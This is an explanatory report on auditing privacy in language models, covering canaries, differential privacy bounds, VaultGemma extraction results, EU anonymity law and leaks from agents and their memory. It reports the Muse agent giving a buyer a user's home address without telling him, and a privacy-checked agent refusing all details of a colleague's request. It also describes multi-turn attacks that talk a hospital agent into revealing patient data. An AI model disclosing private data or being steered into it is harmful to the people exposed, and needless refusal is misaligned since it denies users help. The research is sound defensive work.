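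Canaries containing invented tokens can be used to check a differential privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers every possible record, however strange. They are less useful for measuring how exposed ordinary people's records are, because no real record contains an invented token. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, therefore have a language model write canaries that resemble the private data, with the temperature set high enough to make them unusual. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails using low-rank adaptation, and found these canaries easier to detect and extract than earlier designs, including ones made from unlikely pairs of tokens. To correct for guessing, they also subtract the number of control canaries that the model completes correctly.

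Changes that seem minor can greatly affect the reading. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, from researchers at OpenAI, varied how canaries with four-digit codes appear in fine-tuning data. In each one, the model had to output the code:

- When the prompt also contained the code, GPT-OSS-20B learned to copy it. With the code hidden at test time, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. When the training prompts left the code out, exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 by 16 appearances.
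- Moving a canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised median exposure in Qwen3-1.7B from 3.3 to 6.8.
- Adding other canaries that appeared more often raised the exposure of canaries that appeared four times from 3.4 to the maximum, again in GPT-OSS-20B.

The last result complicates using canaries to find out how many repetitions are safe, because the answer depends on which other canaries are in the data. A company that fine-tunes on customer emails should at least plant its canaries in the same places and form as the real personal details.

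Canaries change the training data and directly test only the planted records. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) proposes scoring every real record during training by how much its gradient differs from the others in its batch. In the paper's experiments, the score strongly predicted which sequences could be extracted. A developer could use it to find records that need attention, but it doesn't test a claimed ε.

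### The proved value and the measured value

A privately trained model has a true ε that nobody knows. The proof gives an upper bound on it and the audit gives a lower bound:

measured ε ≤ true ε ≤ proved ε

If the measured ε is higher than the proved one by more than chance can explain, the proof or the software contains a mistake. Much more often the measured value is lower, as when Panda and colleagues measured 1 for a proved value of 4. The real ε may still be higher than the measured one, though people may want to rely on the lower number because a small proved ε tends to make a model less accurate.

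*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) discusses possible causes of the gap. The proof may be loose because the calculations that add up the privacy loss from each training step lose some precision. The proof also covers an attacker who has seen the model after every step, whereas a real attacker usually sees only the final model, and perhaps only its replies. The auditor, meanwhile, may not have found the most revealing canary or the best test for it.

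The first two explanations would mean that the model is more private than the proof shows, but they probably explain less of the gap than developers would like. Modi and colleagues note that audits of DP-SGD have come within about 30% of the proved value in a range of settings, including some where the auditor had only the final model. It would be odd if the same proofs were far too pessimistic about language models. Weak canaries and the small number of guesses are more likely reasons for the low figures there.

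Modi and colleagues also reduced the measured value to nearly zero, with almost no loss of accuracy, by adding a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual examples during training. The proved ε stayed the same. They acknowledge that this could mean either that the true ε is lower or that current audits miss some leakage. A filter that removes the canaries would produce a low measured value in either case, and it may do little to protect a patient whose notes look ordinary enough to stay in the training data. They also say that the measured value does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

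An auditor should therefore report both the measured value, which can show that a guarantee is false, and the proved value, which is the only one that limits what a better attack could do.

### What VaultGemma guarantees

VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and was trained on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2. It guarantees differential privacy with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence doesn't correspond to a single document or person.

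The guarantee also treats repeated sequences as separate records. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues write that a document could enter the mixture up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. The web can contain further copies of the same text. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement *VaultGemma* that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. They add that protecting each user would be better where data can be matched to users.

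In Google's own test, VaultGemma reproduced none of about a million training passages, exactly or approximately, when given the 50 tokens before each one. Earlier Gemma models all reproduced some. But the test used a random sample, which consists mostly of passages that appear rarely in the training data, and the differential privacy guarantee covers those best.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public training dataset. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows a model to learn text that appears in many sequences, but it shows that readers can infer little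 about such text from the phrase "no detectable memorisation". The private training may have helped less than the comparison with Gemma 2 suggests, because that model is twice as large and larger models memorise more.

Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the replies matched real people. The researchers accept that these matches aren't evidence of memorisation, because they could not check the training data.

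### What private training costs in accuracy

VaultGemma scores 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B. One would expect a model trained with differential privacy to recall fewer facts. The lower score would be easy to accept if VaultGemma flagged the questions it couldn't answer.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that differentially private models tend to make things up. They had models write articles, split each article into separate claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, which is differentially private, and about 50% of those from ordinary Gemma models, including one trained on the same data. The figure for GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and cannot have trained on these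 articles, was 39.1%.

Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about recent AI systems. The share of supported claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning, and afterward it was 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. At an ε of 8, the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. Human reviewers also found fewer supported claims at an ε of 16 than without privacy.

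Noise in training likely causes this by spreading the model's probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. Private training can therefore reduce privacy failures while increasing integrity failures, and an audit that measures only leakage would miss the increase. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether training a model to admit uncertainty would reduce the problem.

### When differential privacy prevents extraction

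The person whom a record describes mostly wants to know whether a stranger can get their phone number out of the model. Che and colleagues prove when a small enough ε settles that question. It depends on how hard the secret was to guess in the first place, which they measure by its min-entropy:

H = −log₂(probability of the most likely value)

Ten random digits have a min-entropy of about 33.2 bits, and four have about 13.3. An email address that an attacker could guess correctly 30% of the time has only 1.7.

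Suppose an attacker can send the model as many prompts as they like but must end up with a list of at most m guesses. Under pure differential privacy, the chance that the list contains the secret is at most τ (for any τ up to one half) if

H ≥ ε × log₂ e + log₂(m / τ)

Without the record in the training data, m guesses succeed with probability at most m × 2^(−H). Training on the record can multiply this probability by at most e^ε. The condition follows from requiring the product to be at most τ and taking logarithms.

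For an ε of 5, 100 guesses and a tolerable risk of 1%, the first term is 5 × 1.44, or about 7.2 bits, and the second is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. The secret needs about 20.5 bits in total. Ten random digits are more than enough, and the attacker's chance of success is then at most about 1 in 700,000.

A secret with only four unknown digits does not meet the condition. This case is realistic, because an attacker may already know the area code and the first digits of an office's phone numbers. A hundred blind guesses would find the last four digits 1% of the time, and an ε of 5 allows that rate to rise as high as 99%. Che and colleagues show that the threshold is exact for secrets whose values are all equally likely. Below it, some procedure with the same ε would exceed the tolerable risk, though that procedure may look nothing like ordinary training. When a secret fails the condition,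 ε alone doesn't rule out extraction, and the auditor has to test for it.

Min-entropy must account for everything the attacker knows, including the rest of the training data. An office phone number that appears on thousands of web pages has almost no min-entropy, which is why Liu and colleagues found that differential privacy sets no upper limit on extraction in general. It does set an upper limit for secrets that are hard enough to guess.

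DP-SGD normally has a δ above zero, so its guarantee isn't pure. The corresponding bound is

chance of extraction ≤ δ + e^ε × chance of guessing without the record

With VaultGemma's ε of 2, 100 guesses would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of finding a random ten-digit number that appeared in only one sequence. If only the last four digits were unknown, the chance would be at most 7.4%, compared with 1% for blind guessing.

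An auditor can use the same calculation to determine which canaries can disprove a claimed ε by extraction. Suppose the auditor plants four-digit codes once each and allows 100 guesses per code. Even recovering half of them would be consistent with an ε of 5. With one guess per code, an ε of 5 allows a success rate of only about 1.5%, so recovering half would disprove the claim. With longer random codes, the auditor can allow more guesses and still be able to disprove it.

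An auditor should run extraction tests as well as loss-based ones, because Che and colleagues also prove that loss-based scores can be high when extractability is low, and vice versa.

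## When a model counts as anonymous in law

A developer whose model resists extraction has a legal reason to make the stronger claim that the model contains no personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, so a model that contains none is anonymous in law, and the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. If Jane asked the developer to erase her phone number from the weights, the developer could reply that the weights do not contain it.

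The GDPR can still apply to the training and to later use. Suppose a hospital unlawfully fine-tunes a model on patient notes. The regulator can act against the training whatever happens to the model afterwards. If the hospital can show that the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of running it. If the model holds patients' data, the unlawful training might make running it unlawful too. In that case, another company should check how the hospital developed the model before deploying it. Any new patient data that staff type into the model falls under the GDPR whether or not the model is anonymous.

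These rules come from *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), an independent body that promotes consistent application of the GDPR. The EDPB wrote the opinion at the Irish regulator's request to guide national authorities, which decide each case themselves.

### The test in Opinion 28/2024

The EDPB rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Some such models never are, for example one that a developer fine-tunes on a person's voice recordings to mimic the voice. Other models count as anonymous only if both of the following are insignificantly likely for any person whose data the developer used in training:

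1. Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods.
2. Someone obtains that person's data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

Direct extraction here means working on the model itself, with little or no use of the query interface. Output filters and refusal training can therefore help prevent extraction through queries but may do nothing to prevent direct extraction.

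Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on the training data and the model, who can get access, what else an attacker knows, how much time and money the attack would take, and the technology available. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one, but the assessment also has to cover people who get hold of the model without permission.

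The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB wants authorities to look for:

- risk assessments, and any advice from the company's data protection officer
- the sources of the training data, and what the developer did to leave out or disguise personal data
- training methods that reduce memorisation, differential privacy in particular
- reports of attack tests, including who ran them, when, how and with what results
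- what the developer told users and deployers about the remaining risk

If an authority can't confirm from these documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rules without first extracting anyone's data.

### Which measurements bear on the test

The opinion names kinds of attack but no metrics or pass marks. The table matches its requirements with the measurements that could support them.

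| Requirement | Useful measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction is unlikely | Probability of each target, calculated from the weights; canary exposure | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Queries are unlikely to reveal personal data | Repeated sampling through the normal interface, with a guessing baseline | Rare outputs; whether a correct guess counts |
| This holds for any person | Scores of the most exposed records; a proved epsilon | People who appear in many records |
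| The means are reasonably likely | Number of attempts needed, and their price | Who would try, and what they already know |
| The model is safe if it gets out | The same tests without filters, and after further fine-tuning | How likely a theft or leak is |

Membership inference doesn't fit neatly into either half of the test, but the EDPB lists it among the attacks a developer should test. It belongs on that list because membership in the training data can by itself reveal a diagnosis. A developer can't substitute extraction results for a membership inference test, because Hayes and colleagues found that the results of the two attacks were uncorrelated.

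The 230,000 attempts that Hayes and colleagues calculated for their easiest record would cost less than the number suggests. If a service charged $10 per million output tokens, that many attempts at a 50-token passage would cost $115, plus the cost of the prompts. The harder part for the attacker is obtaining the 50 tokens that come before the passage and recognising the right answer among 230,000 outputs.

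### What no measurement can settle

No experiment can determine how small a likelihood has to be before it is insignificant. The French data protection authority, CNIL, asked companies and others whether a threshold could be set. Its *Questionnaire sur l’application du RGPD aux modèles d’IA Synthèse des réponses* (2025) reports that five respondents said no and four said yes. Those in favour suggested using differential privacy or a maximum success rate for attacks. Those against objected that the methods were not robust enough, and that any threshold would depend on the model and on how much personal data went into it. The split is weak evidence of expert opinion, because the consultation drew only 27 replies, most from people in legal roles and none from anyone working directly on information security.

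Testing a sample also cannot establish a claim about "any person." Suppose a developer picks 10,000 people at random from the training data, tries to extract their phone numbers, and recovers none. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.03% of the numbers in the training data are extractable by that method. If the data covers ten million people, up to about 3,000 numbers could still be extractable.

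Differential privacy does better here because it covers every record and also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But someone still has to decide whether the limit it sets is low enough. With VaultGemma's epsilon of 2, 100 guesses at the last four digits of a phone number could still succeed up to 7.4% of the time. That is hard to call insignificant, though it is a worst case and the real figure may be much lower.

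It is also unclear whether correct guesses count against a model's anonymity. The EDPB says that an anonymous model's outputs must not relate to the people whose data the developer used in training. Read literally, this could cover jane.doe@acme.com if Jane's record was in the training data, even if the model would have guessed the address without it. The EDPB also mentions data that is inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. Whether a false statement breaches the GDPR's duty of accuracy is a separate matter. An auditor can measure how much of the output is guesswork, but only a regulator or a court can decide whether guesses count.

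### PANAME

In June 2025, CNIL and its partners began building a tool to run such tests. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the launch announcement, gives three reasons why companies rarely use the attacks researchers publish: the literature is scattered, the code needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and there is no standard for writing the tests. CNIL steers the project and provides the legal framework. PEReN, a French government unit for digital regulation, is mainly responsible for the software. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI and a research project led by the institute Inria supply the technical and scientific expertise.

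CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to test the library, explains three families of attack. They apply to classifiers and other models as well as to chatbots:

- Membership inference uses the model's confidence on a record, sometimes with comparison models as in LiRA.
- Attribute inference starts from a partial profile, such as a person's age, sex and postcode. The auditor tries different incomes and sees which one makes the model most confident.
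- Model inversion starts from random noise and changes it step by step to make the model more confident that it shows a particular person. The result can be a blurred but recognisable face.

CNIL distinguishes attribute inference from a statistical guess, for example that people in a certain neighbourhood are often rich, but the procedure it describes doesn't separate the two by itself. A model could be most confident about an income of €80,000 because the man's own record was in its training data, or because most of his neighbours earn about that much. An auditor would need a model trained without his record to tell which.

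Running the tests can count as processing personal data, so CNIL told participants to identify a legal basis, work in a secure environment, restrict access to the results and not use them to make decisions about individuals.

The partners announced the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, and CNIL put it online the next day (Aubard, 2026, *PANAME*). About thirty companies had volunteered to try it before release. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* describes five audit steps, from connecting to the model to generating a report, which can be run with black-box or white-box access. It also reports the partners' warning that a clean result does not rule out leaks.

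That warning matches the EDPB's position that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in the test. A clean PANAME report could therefore support a claim of anonymity, but it can't certify that a model is anonymous. One reply to CNIL's consultation also pointed out that developers could optimise their models to pass published tests. A common tool should still make results easier to compare, and finding a leak with it gives a developer definite evidence of a problem.

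### What the Irish regulator sees before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025 and reports a significant rise in AI cases, partly due to generative AI. Companies take part voluntarily, and the regulator tries to identify serious risks and influence a product's design before it reaches the European market.

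This supervision is separate from formal inquiries and closer to advice than to an audit in the strict sense. The regulator groups its observations on AI technologies under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, with no separate heading for anonymity. One plausible reason is that a chatbot service handles its users' personal data whatever the model's weights contain, so proving the model anonymous would leave most of these questions open.

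### Do the weights contain personal data?

The EDPB's test assumes that a model can hold personal data even when nobody is querying it. Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view in a 2024 discussion paper, and some respondents to CNIL's consultation cited it to argue that the GDPR does not apply to models. Stout (2026) makes a similar argument from US law in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief for the International Center for Law and Economics.

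The argument starts from how models work. The weights encode probabilities over sequences of tokens, and no single weight belongs to any one person. Nobody can look up a person's record in them as they could in a database. When a model outputs something about a person, it generates the text from those probabilities, and the text may well be a guess. One reply to CNIL added that extraction takes work and its results are uncertain, so possessing a model is not the same as storing personal data. On this view, harm occurs when an output discloses something about a person, and the law should apply at that point. Stout shows that US federal privacy statutes mostly work this way, because they regulate what particular organisations, such as hospitals and lenders, do with identifiable information.

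Treating weights as personal data could also impose heavy duties for little benefit. A small company that downloads an open model might become responsible for data about people it cannot identify, with no practical way to find or delete that data.

The opposing argument is that the format of information doesn't matter if someone can recover it. Compressing a customer list doesn't make it anonymous, even though the compressed file contains no readable phone numbers. The EDPB says that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. CNIL compares training to compression that can keep traces of individual records, but accepts that a model does not store a face as a hard disk does. The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than about whether being able to recover the data amounts to holding it.

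This side also rejects the claim that only outputs matter. ChatGPT seemed unusually private until Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that made it release training data. The people whose data it released were already at risk before anyone found the prompt, and a law that applied only to disclosures would have given the developer less reason to look for such weaknesses.

Stout's evidence that memorisation is rare is weaker than it appears. He estimates the extraction rate from GPT-2 at about 0.1% by dividing 604 confirmed copies by more than 600,000 outputs. But Carlini and colleagues checked only the 1,800 most suspicious outputs, so 0.1% is a minimum. Stout also classes phone numbers as predictable text with few plausible continuations, although a random ten-digit number has ten billion possible values. He has better support for saying that a private person's details are unlikely to leak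 if they appeared only once, at least for pre-training data. Fine-tuned models can leak such details much more readily.

### What extraction evidence can decide

Extraction tests can settle some of the factual disagreements, such as how often a model reveals private people's details, how much it costs to extract them, and whether an attacker can tell true answers from false ones. Al Sahili and colleagues found that nearly half of their highest-ranked completions were wrong, which supports the claim that extraction gives uncertain results. But some who replied to CNIL noted that an attacker can often check an answer by using a search engine or calling the phone number.

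Under the EDPB's test, one verified case can be enough to defeat a claim that a model is anonymous. If an auditor extracts a private person's random phone number by affordable means and confirms that it came from the training data, a low average extraction rate doesn't make the model anonymous. Stout could accept that this result proves one disclosure and still deny that the weights are a store of personal data. More extractions would not change his mind, because his objection is about what the law should regulate.

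For memorised records, the EDPB's view fits the GDPR better. The GDPR covers "any information" relating to an identifiable person and treats storing it as processing, whereas Stout's statutes are American and mostly concern disclosure. The EDPB's view is less convincing for guesses. A model that would produce Jane's address without having trained on her record doesn't store it in any useful sense. Regulators could instead test whether training on a person's record made their data easier to recover, which counterfactual memorisation measures. The EDPB has not adopted that test, and the wider rules are also unfinished. According to dig.watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, CNIL plans to clarify how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous.

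## Personal data leaked from prompts, documents and memory

Even a model that counts as anonymous can leak personal data it receives while running. That data includes what users type, documents the software retrieves, tool results, and memories stored from earlier conversations. The risk is greatest with agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages.

In September 2026, Matt Robb of Toronto let Meta's agent Muse sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a sale, gave the buyer Robb's address and sent a message saying Robb was there, all without telling him. The buyer, a stranger, turned up outside his house late at night.

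Nobody attacked Muse, and the model didn't need to have trained on Robb's address. The extraction and membership tests described so far would therefore miss this kind of leak, and training with differential privacy would not prevent it. The fault can also lie outside the model, so an audit for these leaks has to test the whole system. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) describes a software bug that let Microsoft's assistant summarise emails labelled confidential, despite controls meant to stop it.

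Data that a system receives while running can later become training data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents, but dropped the plans after it objected. It also says that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know that an agent may read their messages.

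### Is research attention misplaced?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that researchers have concentrated on memorised training data, while the most pressing harms come from other sources. They sorted 1,322 AI privacy papers from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 by the kind of incident each could help with.

| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
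|---|---|
| The model reveals training data | 48.4% |
| The provider exposes chats, through a breach or terms that users did not understand | 43.6% |
| The model infers personal traits from text or photos | 5.8% |
| The system leaks chats or documents it is working with | 2.0% |
| The model gathers scattered public facts about someone | 0.2% |

These figures support the argument less strongly than they seem to. The top category includes work on differential privacy, unlearning and model theft, so well under half of the papers may concern memorisation itself. The count also starts in 2016, years before anyone used chatbot agents, and covers deep learning in general. The shares for 2025 alone would be a fairer test.

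The smallest shares are also imprecise. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, and it classified 96% of a sample of 50 correctly. An error rate of 4% would put about 53 of the 1,322 papers in the wrong category, twice as many as the roughly 26 papers in the category for leaks from running systems.

A count of papers can't show which harms are worst. In one of the largest incidents that Mireshghallah and Li describe, more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became searchable online. That incident belongs to the category with the second-most papers, but they argue that this research mostly develops ways to avoid collecting data centrally, which does little for people whose provider collects it anyway.

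Mireshghallah and Li are still probably right that running systems had received too little attention. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reached the same view, though without counting papers. The gap has since narrowed, and most of the experiments below are from 2026. Work on memorisation is still worthwhile, and Mireshghallah and Li accept that fine-tuned models pose a real risk.

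### Contextual integrity

An assistant has to pass on personal data to do tasks such as booking a doctor's appointment, so an auditor needs a way to tell a leak from an ordinary use of the same information. Most researchers follow Nissenbaum (2004), who argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Researchers who apply the theory to AI describe each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which the sender passes it on.

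Suppose Jane has epilepsy, and her AI assistant can read her email and medical records. It sends one message to her new neurologist and another to her employer.

| | Message to the neurologist | Message to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Jane Doe, born 4 March 1988, has epilepsy." | "She can't come in on Thursday. The seizures are back." |
| Sender | Jane's assistant | Jane's assistant |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her manager |
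| Subject | Jane | Jane |
| Type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, by implication |
| Condition | In confidence, for treatment | Jane asked only to report an absence |
| Detector of identifiers | Flags it | Passes it |
| Contextual integrity | Appropriate | Violation |

A detector that looks for names, dates of birth and phone numbers would flag the message to the neurologist and miss the one to the manager. The neurologist needs to know whose diagnosis it is. The manager can tell who "she" is without a name, and learns something Jane did not want to share. Removing identifiers would hinder Jane's treatment and leave the harmful disclosure in place.

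Changing the condition alone can change the verdict. If Jane had asked the assistant to tell her manager about the epilepsy so that she could get safer duties, the second message would have been fine. Sellers often give buyers their address, but Robb had not agreed to this buyer or this time.

The theory also covers information that is already public. Nissenbaum developed it partly to explain how surveillance in public places can violate privacy. In an example from Mireshghallah and Li, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Anyone could have read the comment, but few people would have looked for it, and pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

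Asking for consent does not solve the problem. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that people cannot understand everything relevant to their choice when they agree to share data. This is even harder with an agent. Robb, for example, could hardly have foreseen every message Muse might send.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, accepts that contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. But people who accept the theory can still disagree about what the norms are, such as whether a manager should hear of an employee's illness. The people who write a test usually decide which norms it applies, so its leak rate depends on their judgement.

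### How auditors test a running system

Most tests of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Give the system a realistic task, such as answering a colleague's email.
2. Put an invented secret where the system may come across it, and mark it as inappropriate for this recipient.
3. Let the system carry out the task.
4. Have a judge, usually another model, decide whether the recipient learned the secret.

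An agent can disclose personal data explicitly, by writing "she has depression", or by implication, by mentioning her weekly therapy and her prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant. A search for the word "depression" would miss the implied disclosure. If the secret is invented, the model cannot have memorised it, though it could still guess it.

### Leaks without an attacker

In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran such a test on 389 tasks, using working email, chat, calendar and social media software filled with invented records. The agents had to search for the information they needed and often came across protected facts. Three models from different companies judged the final message, and a task counted as a leak if at least two of them found that the message disclosed all or part of a protected fact.

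Wang and Zhang first ran the agents without protection, then with a general instruction to respect privacy. They then added a runtime check, in which a second model lists the information flows that could result from what the agent has read. Before the agent sends anything, this model lets the message through, has the agent make it vaguer, or blocks it. They tried three criteria for the check:

- **Identifiers:** does the message disclose identifying information about someone other than the user?
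- **Necessity:** does the task require this fact?
- **Contextual integrity:** is it appropriate to share this fact with this recipient, through this channel, for this purpose?

The table gives the share of tasks with a leak, and the average helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Agent | No protection | Instruction | Check: identifiers | Check: necessity | Check: contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
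| GPT-5.4 | 33.4% | 27.1% | 23.7% | 20.5% | 17.3% |
| Gemini-Flash-2.5 | 40.3% | 37.6% | 23.5% | 18.7% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 46.5% | 44.5% | 25.1% | 18.6% | 16.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54.8% | 52.1% | 28.8% | 18.5% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8% | 53.9% | 31.4% | 22.4% | 19.3% |
| Average | 46.8% | 43.0% | 26.5% | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| Helpfulness | 2.60 | 2.64 | 2.55 | 2.59 | 2.59 |

The instruction reduced leaks only slightly. The runtime checks reduced them much more and barely lowered average helpfulness, but they roughly doubled token use. Contextual integrity gave the lowest leak rate for every agent, though it averaged only two points lower than necessity.

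How Wang and Zhang applied a criterion mattered more than which one they chose. When they put the same criteria in the instructions to four of the agents, the average leak rate was 40.7%. The second model's checks can't stop a leak of a fact it hasn't listed, and it failed to list about 30% of the protected facts that the agents had read.

Two of the tasks show how hard it is to set the criterion. In one, an agent answered its user's father in a shared channel, and the check rejected the word "Dad" because it revealed the relationship to everyone else there. Many people would not call that a privacy violation. In the other, a colleague asked in a public channel about a patient's appointment. The check rejected two drafts, and the agent then refused to give any details. The judges found no leak but scored the reply 0 for helpfulness. Such failures don't show in the average score, partly because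 agents without protection also scored 0 on about 12% of tasks.

Wang and Zhang had not yet compared the judges' verdicts with those of human reviewers. The judges also agreed with one another least often under the contextual integrity check, so its 17.8% rate is less certain than the others. An auditor who has human verdicts on a sample can correct a leak rate for the judges' errors.

### Audits over many turns

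An attacker can ask for private information indirectly. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) had one model try to get private facts out of another over up to 100 turns. In one setting, the target model represented a hospital helping an insurer verify a claim, and it had a patient's file with each item labelled appropriate or inappropriate to disclose. The attacking model planned its questions and adjusted its approach based on the replies, for example by saying that new guidelines required information about hereditary markers.

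The best attacker got the patient's family medical history in 15 of 20 conversations (75%), compared with 15% for an earlier attack that asked isolated questions. With 20 patients, the true rate for the best attacker could be from about 51% to 91%. When the other party was not hostile, the agents leaked nothing and usually finished within five turns, so finding no leaks with cooperative users is weak evidence that agents will protect data from hostile ones.

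In a second setting, where the agent scheduled job interviews, two earlier attacks got nothing, while the new ones obtained details of confidential meetings or other interviews in 35–55% of conversations. An attacker that planned several steps ahead was most likely to succeed after 10 to 20 exchanges, so an audit that stopped after five would have missed much of the risk. Success also depended on the attacker's ability. Against the same hospital agent, the rate rose from 55% with an attacker of 8 billion parameters to 90% with one of 70 billion.

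Das, Sandler and Fioretto checked their judge of explicit leaks against human annotators. Over six sets of 20 conversations, the judge detected 66 of the 68 leaks that the annotators found and had no false positives. Because only 52 conversations were leak-free, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. Both missed leaks were in the insurance setting, so the best attacker's true count there was 16 out of 20.

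Their test for implied leaks is less convincing. The attacker guesses the patient's mental health condition 20 times from varied versions of the conversation, and the test counts a leak if at least 90% of the guesses agree and match the file. By this measure, one attacker succeeded 70% of the time. Comparing a guess with the file leaves little room for error, but an attacker can guess depression without a leak because it is common, and the attacker also attributed a condition to every patient who had none. The researchers also measured how much the conversation raised the attacker's confidence in the right answer. The rise was usually large when an attack succeeded, but a leak rate should count only cases with such a rise.

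### Why deleting a message may leave copies

Many assistants now keep memories between conversations. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code, and a week later it uses the summary to update her profile. If Alice then deletes her message, the code is still in the summary, the note and the profile.

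Other copies of the code can survive in places Alice never sees. The assistant may have repeated it in its replies, as *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out. Memory software also stores embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and make it searchable. Some databases mark an embedding as deleted without erasing it, and *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that the content can then be reconstructed. Backups also keep deleted data. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory program, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

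Some systems "forget" records without deleting them. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the most common method is to give old records less weight in searches, so the right query can still retrieve them.

### Measuring what remains

The simplest test is to plant a secret, delete it and then ask the agent for it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, define a Forgetting Residue Score as the share of planted secrets that the agent still reveals after deletion. They calculate it separately for original records and summaries, and report the higher figure. When they deleted only the originals, the agents still revealed about 20% of the secrets from summaries, which was no better than with no deletion. The figure was this low only because summarising had already dropped most of the secrets. Rewriting, removing or redacting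 the summaries brought this figure to zero in a test on 50 chat histories.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, add a guessing baseline by running a matching agent that never received the secret:

residue = recovery rate after exposure and deletion − recovery rate without exposure

With a small Qwen model, the residue was 68% on one set of 200 invented profiles and 64% on another, and the matching agents never produced a secret. The summaries in this test copied the original records word for word, so the information was certain to survive. The result shows how readily the model repeats information left in memory, but gives little evidence of how often real products leave it there.

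In the same study, the scoring program recorded no leaks from two other models, although about three quarters of their replies contained the secret. The prompt had told the models to put their answer in one field, but the program checked a different one. Auditors should also keep and search the raw replies.

A secret can also survive in messages that never state it. Suppose a woman deletes the message in which she said she was pregnant, but her assistant still has a clinic booking, an order for prenatal vitamins and a question about parental leave. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets with trails of this kind and measured recovery in two ways. Native recovery is how often the assistant answers correctly using its own search of its memory. Residual recovery is how often the same model answers correctly when it receives all the surviving relevant entries. The difference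 gives

hidden share = (residual recovery − native recovery) / residual recovery

In one set-up, after the disclosing message was deleted, native recovery was 59.9% and residual recovery was 98.2%, so testing only the assistant's own answers would have missed about 39% of the risk. Across all the systems, residual recovery was 85–99%, and it was still 39–76% after a model picked ten more messages to delete. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers planted several independent clues to each secret and gave the model the right entries.

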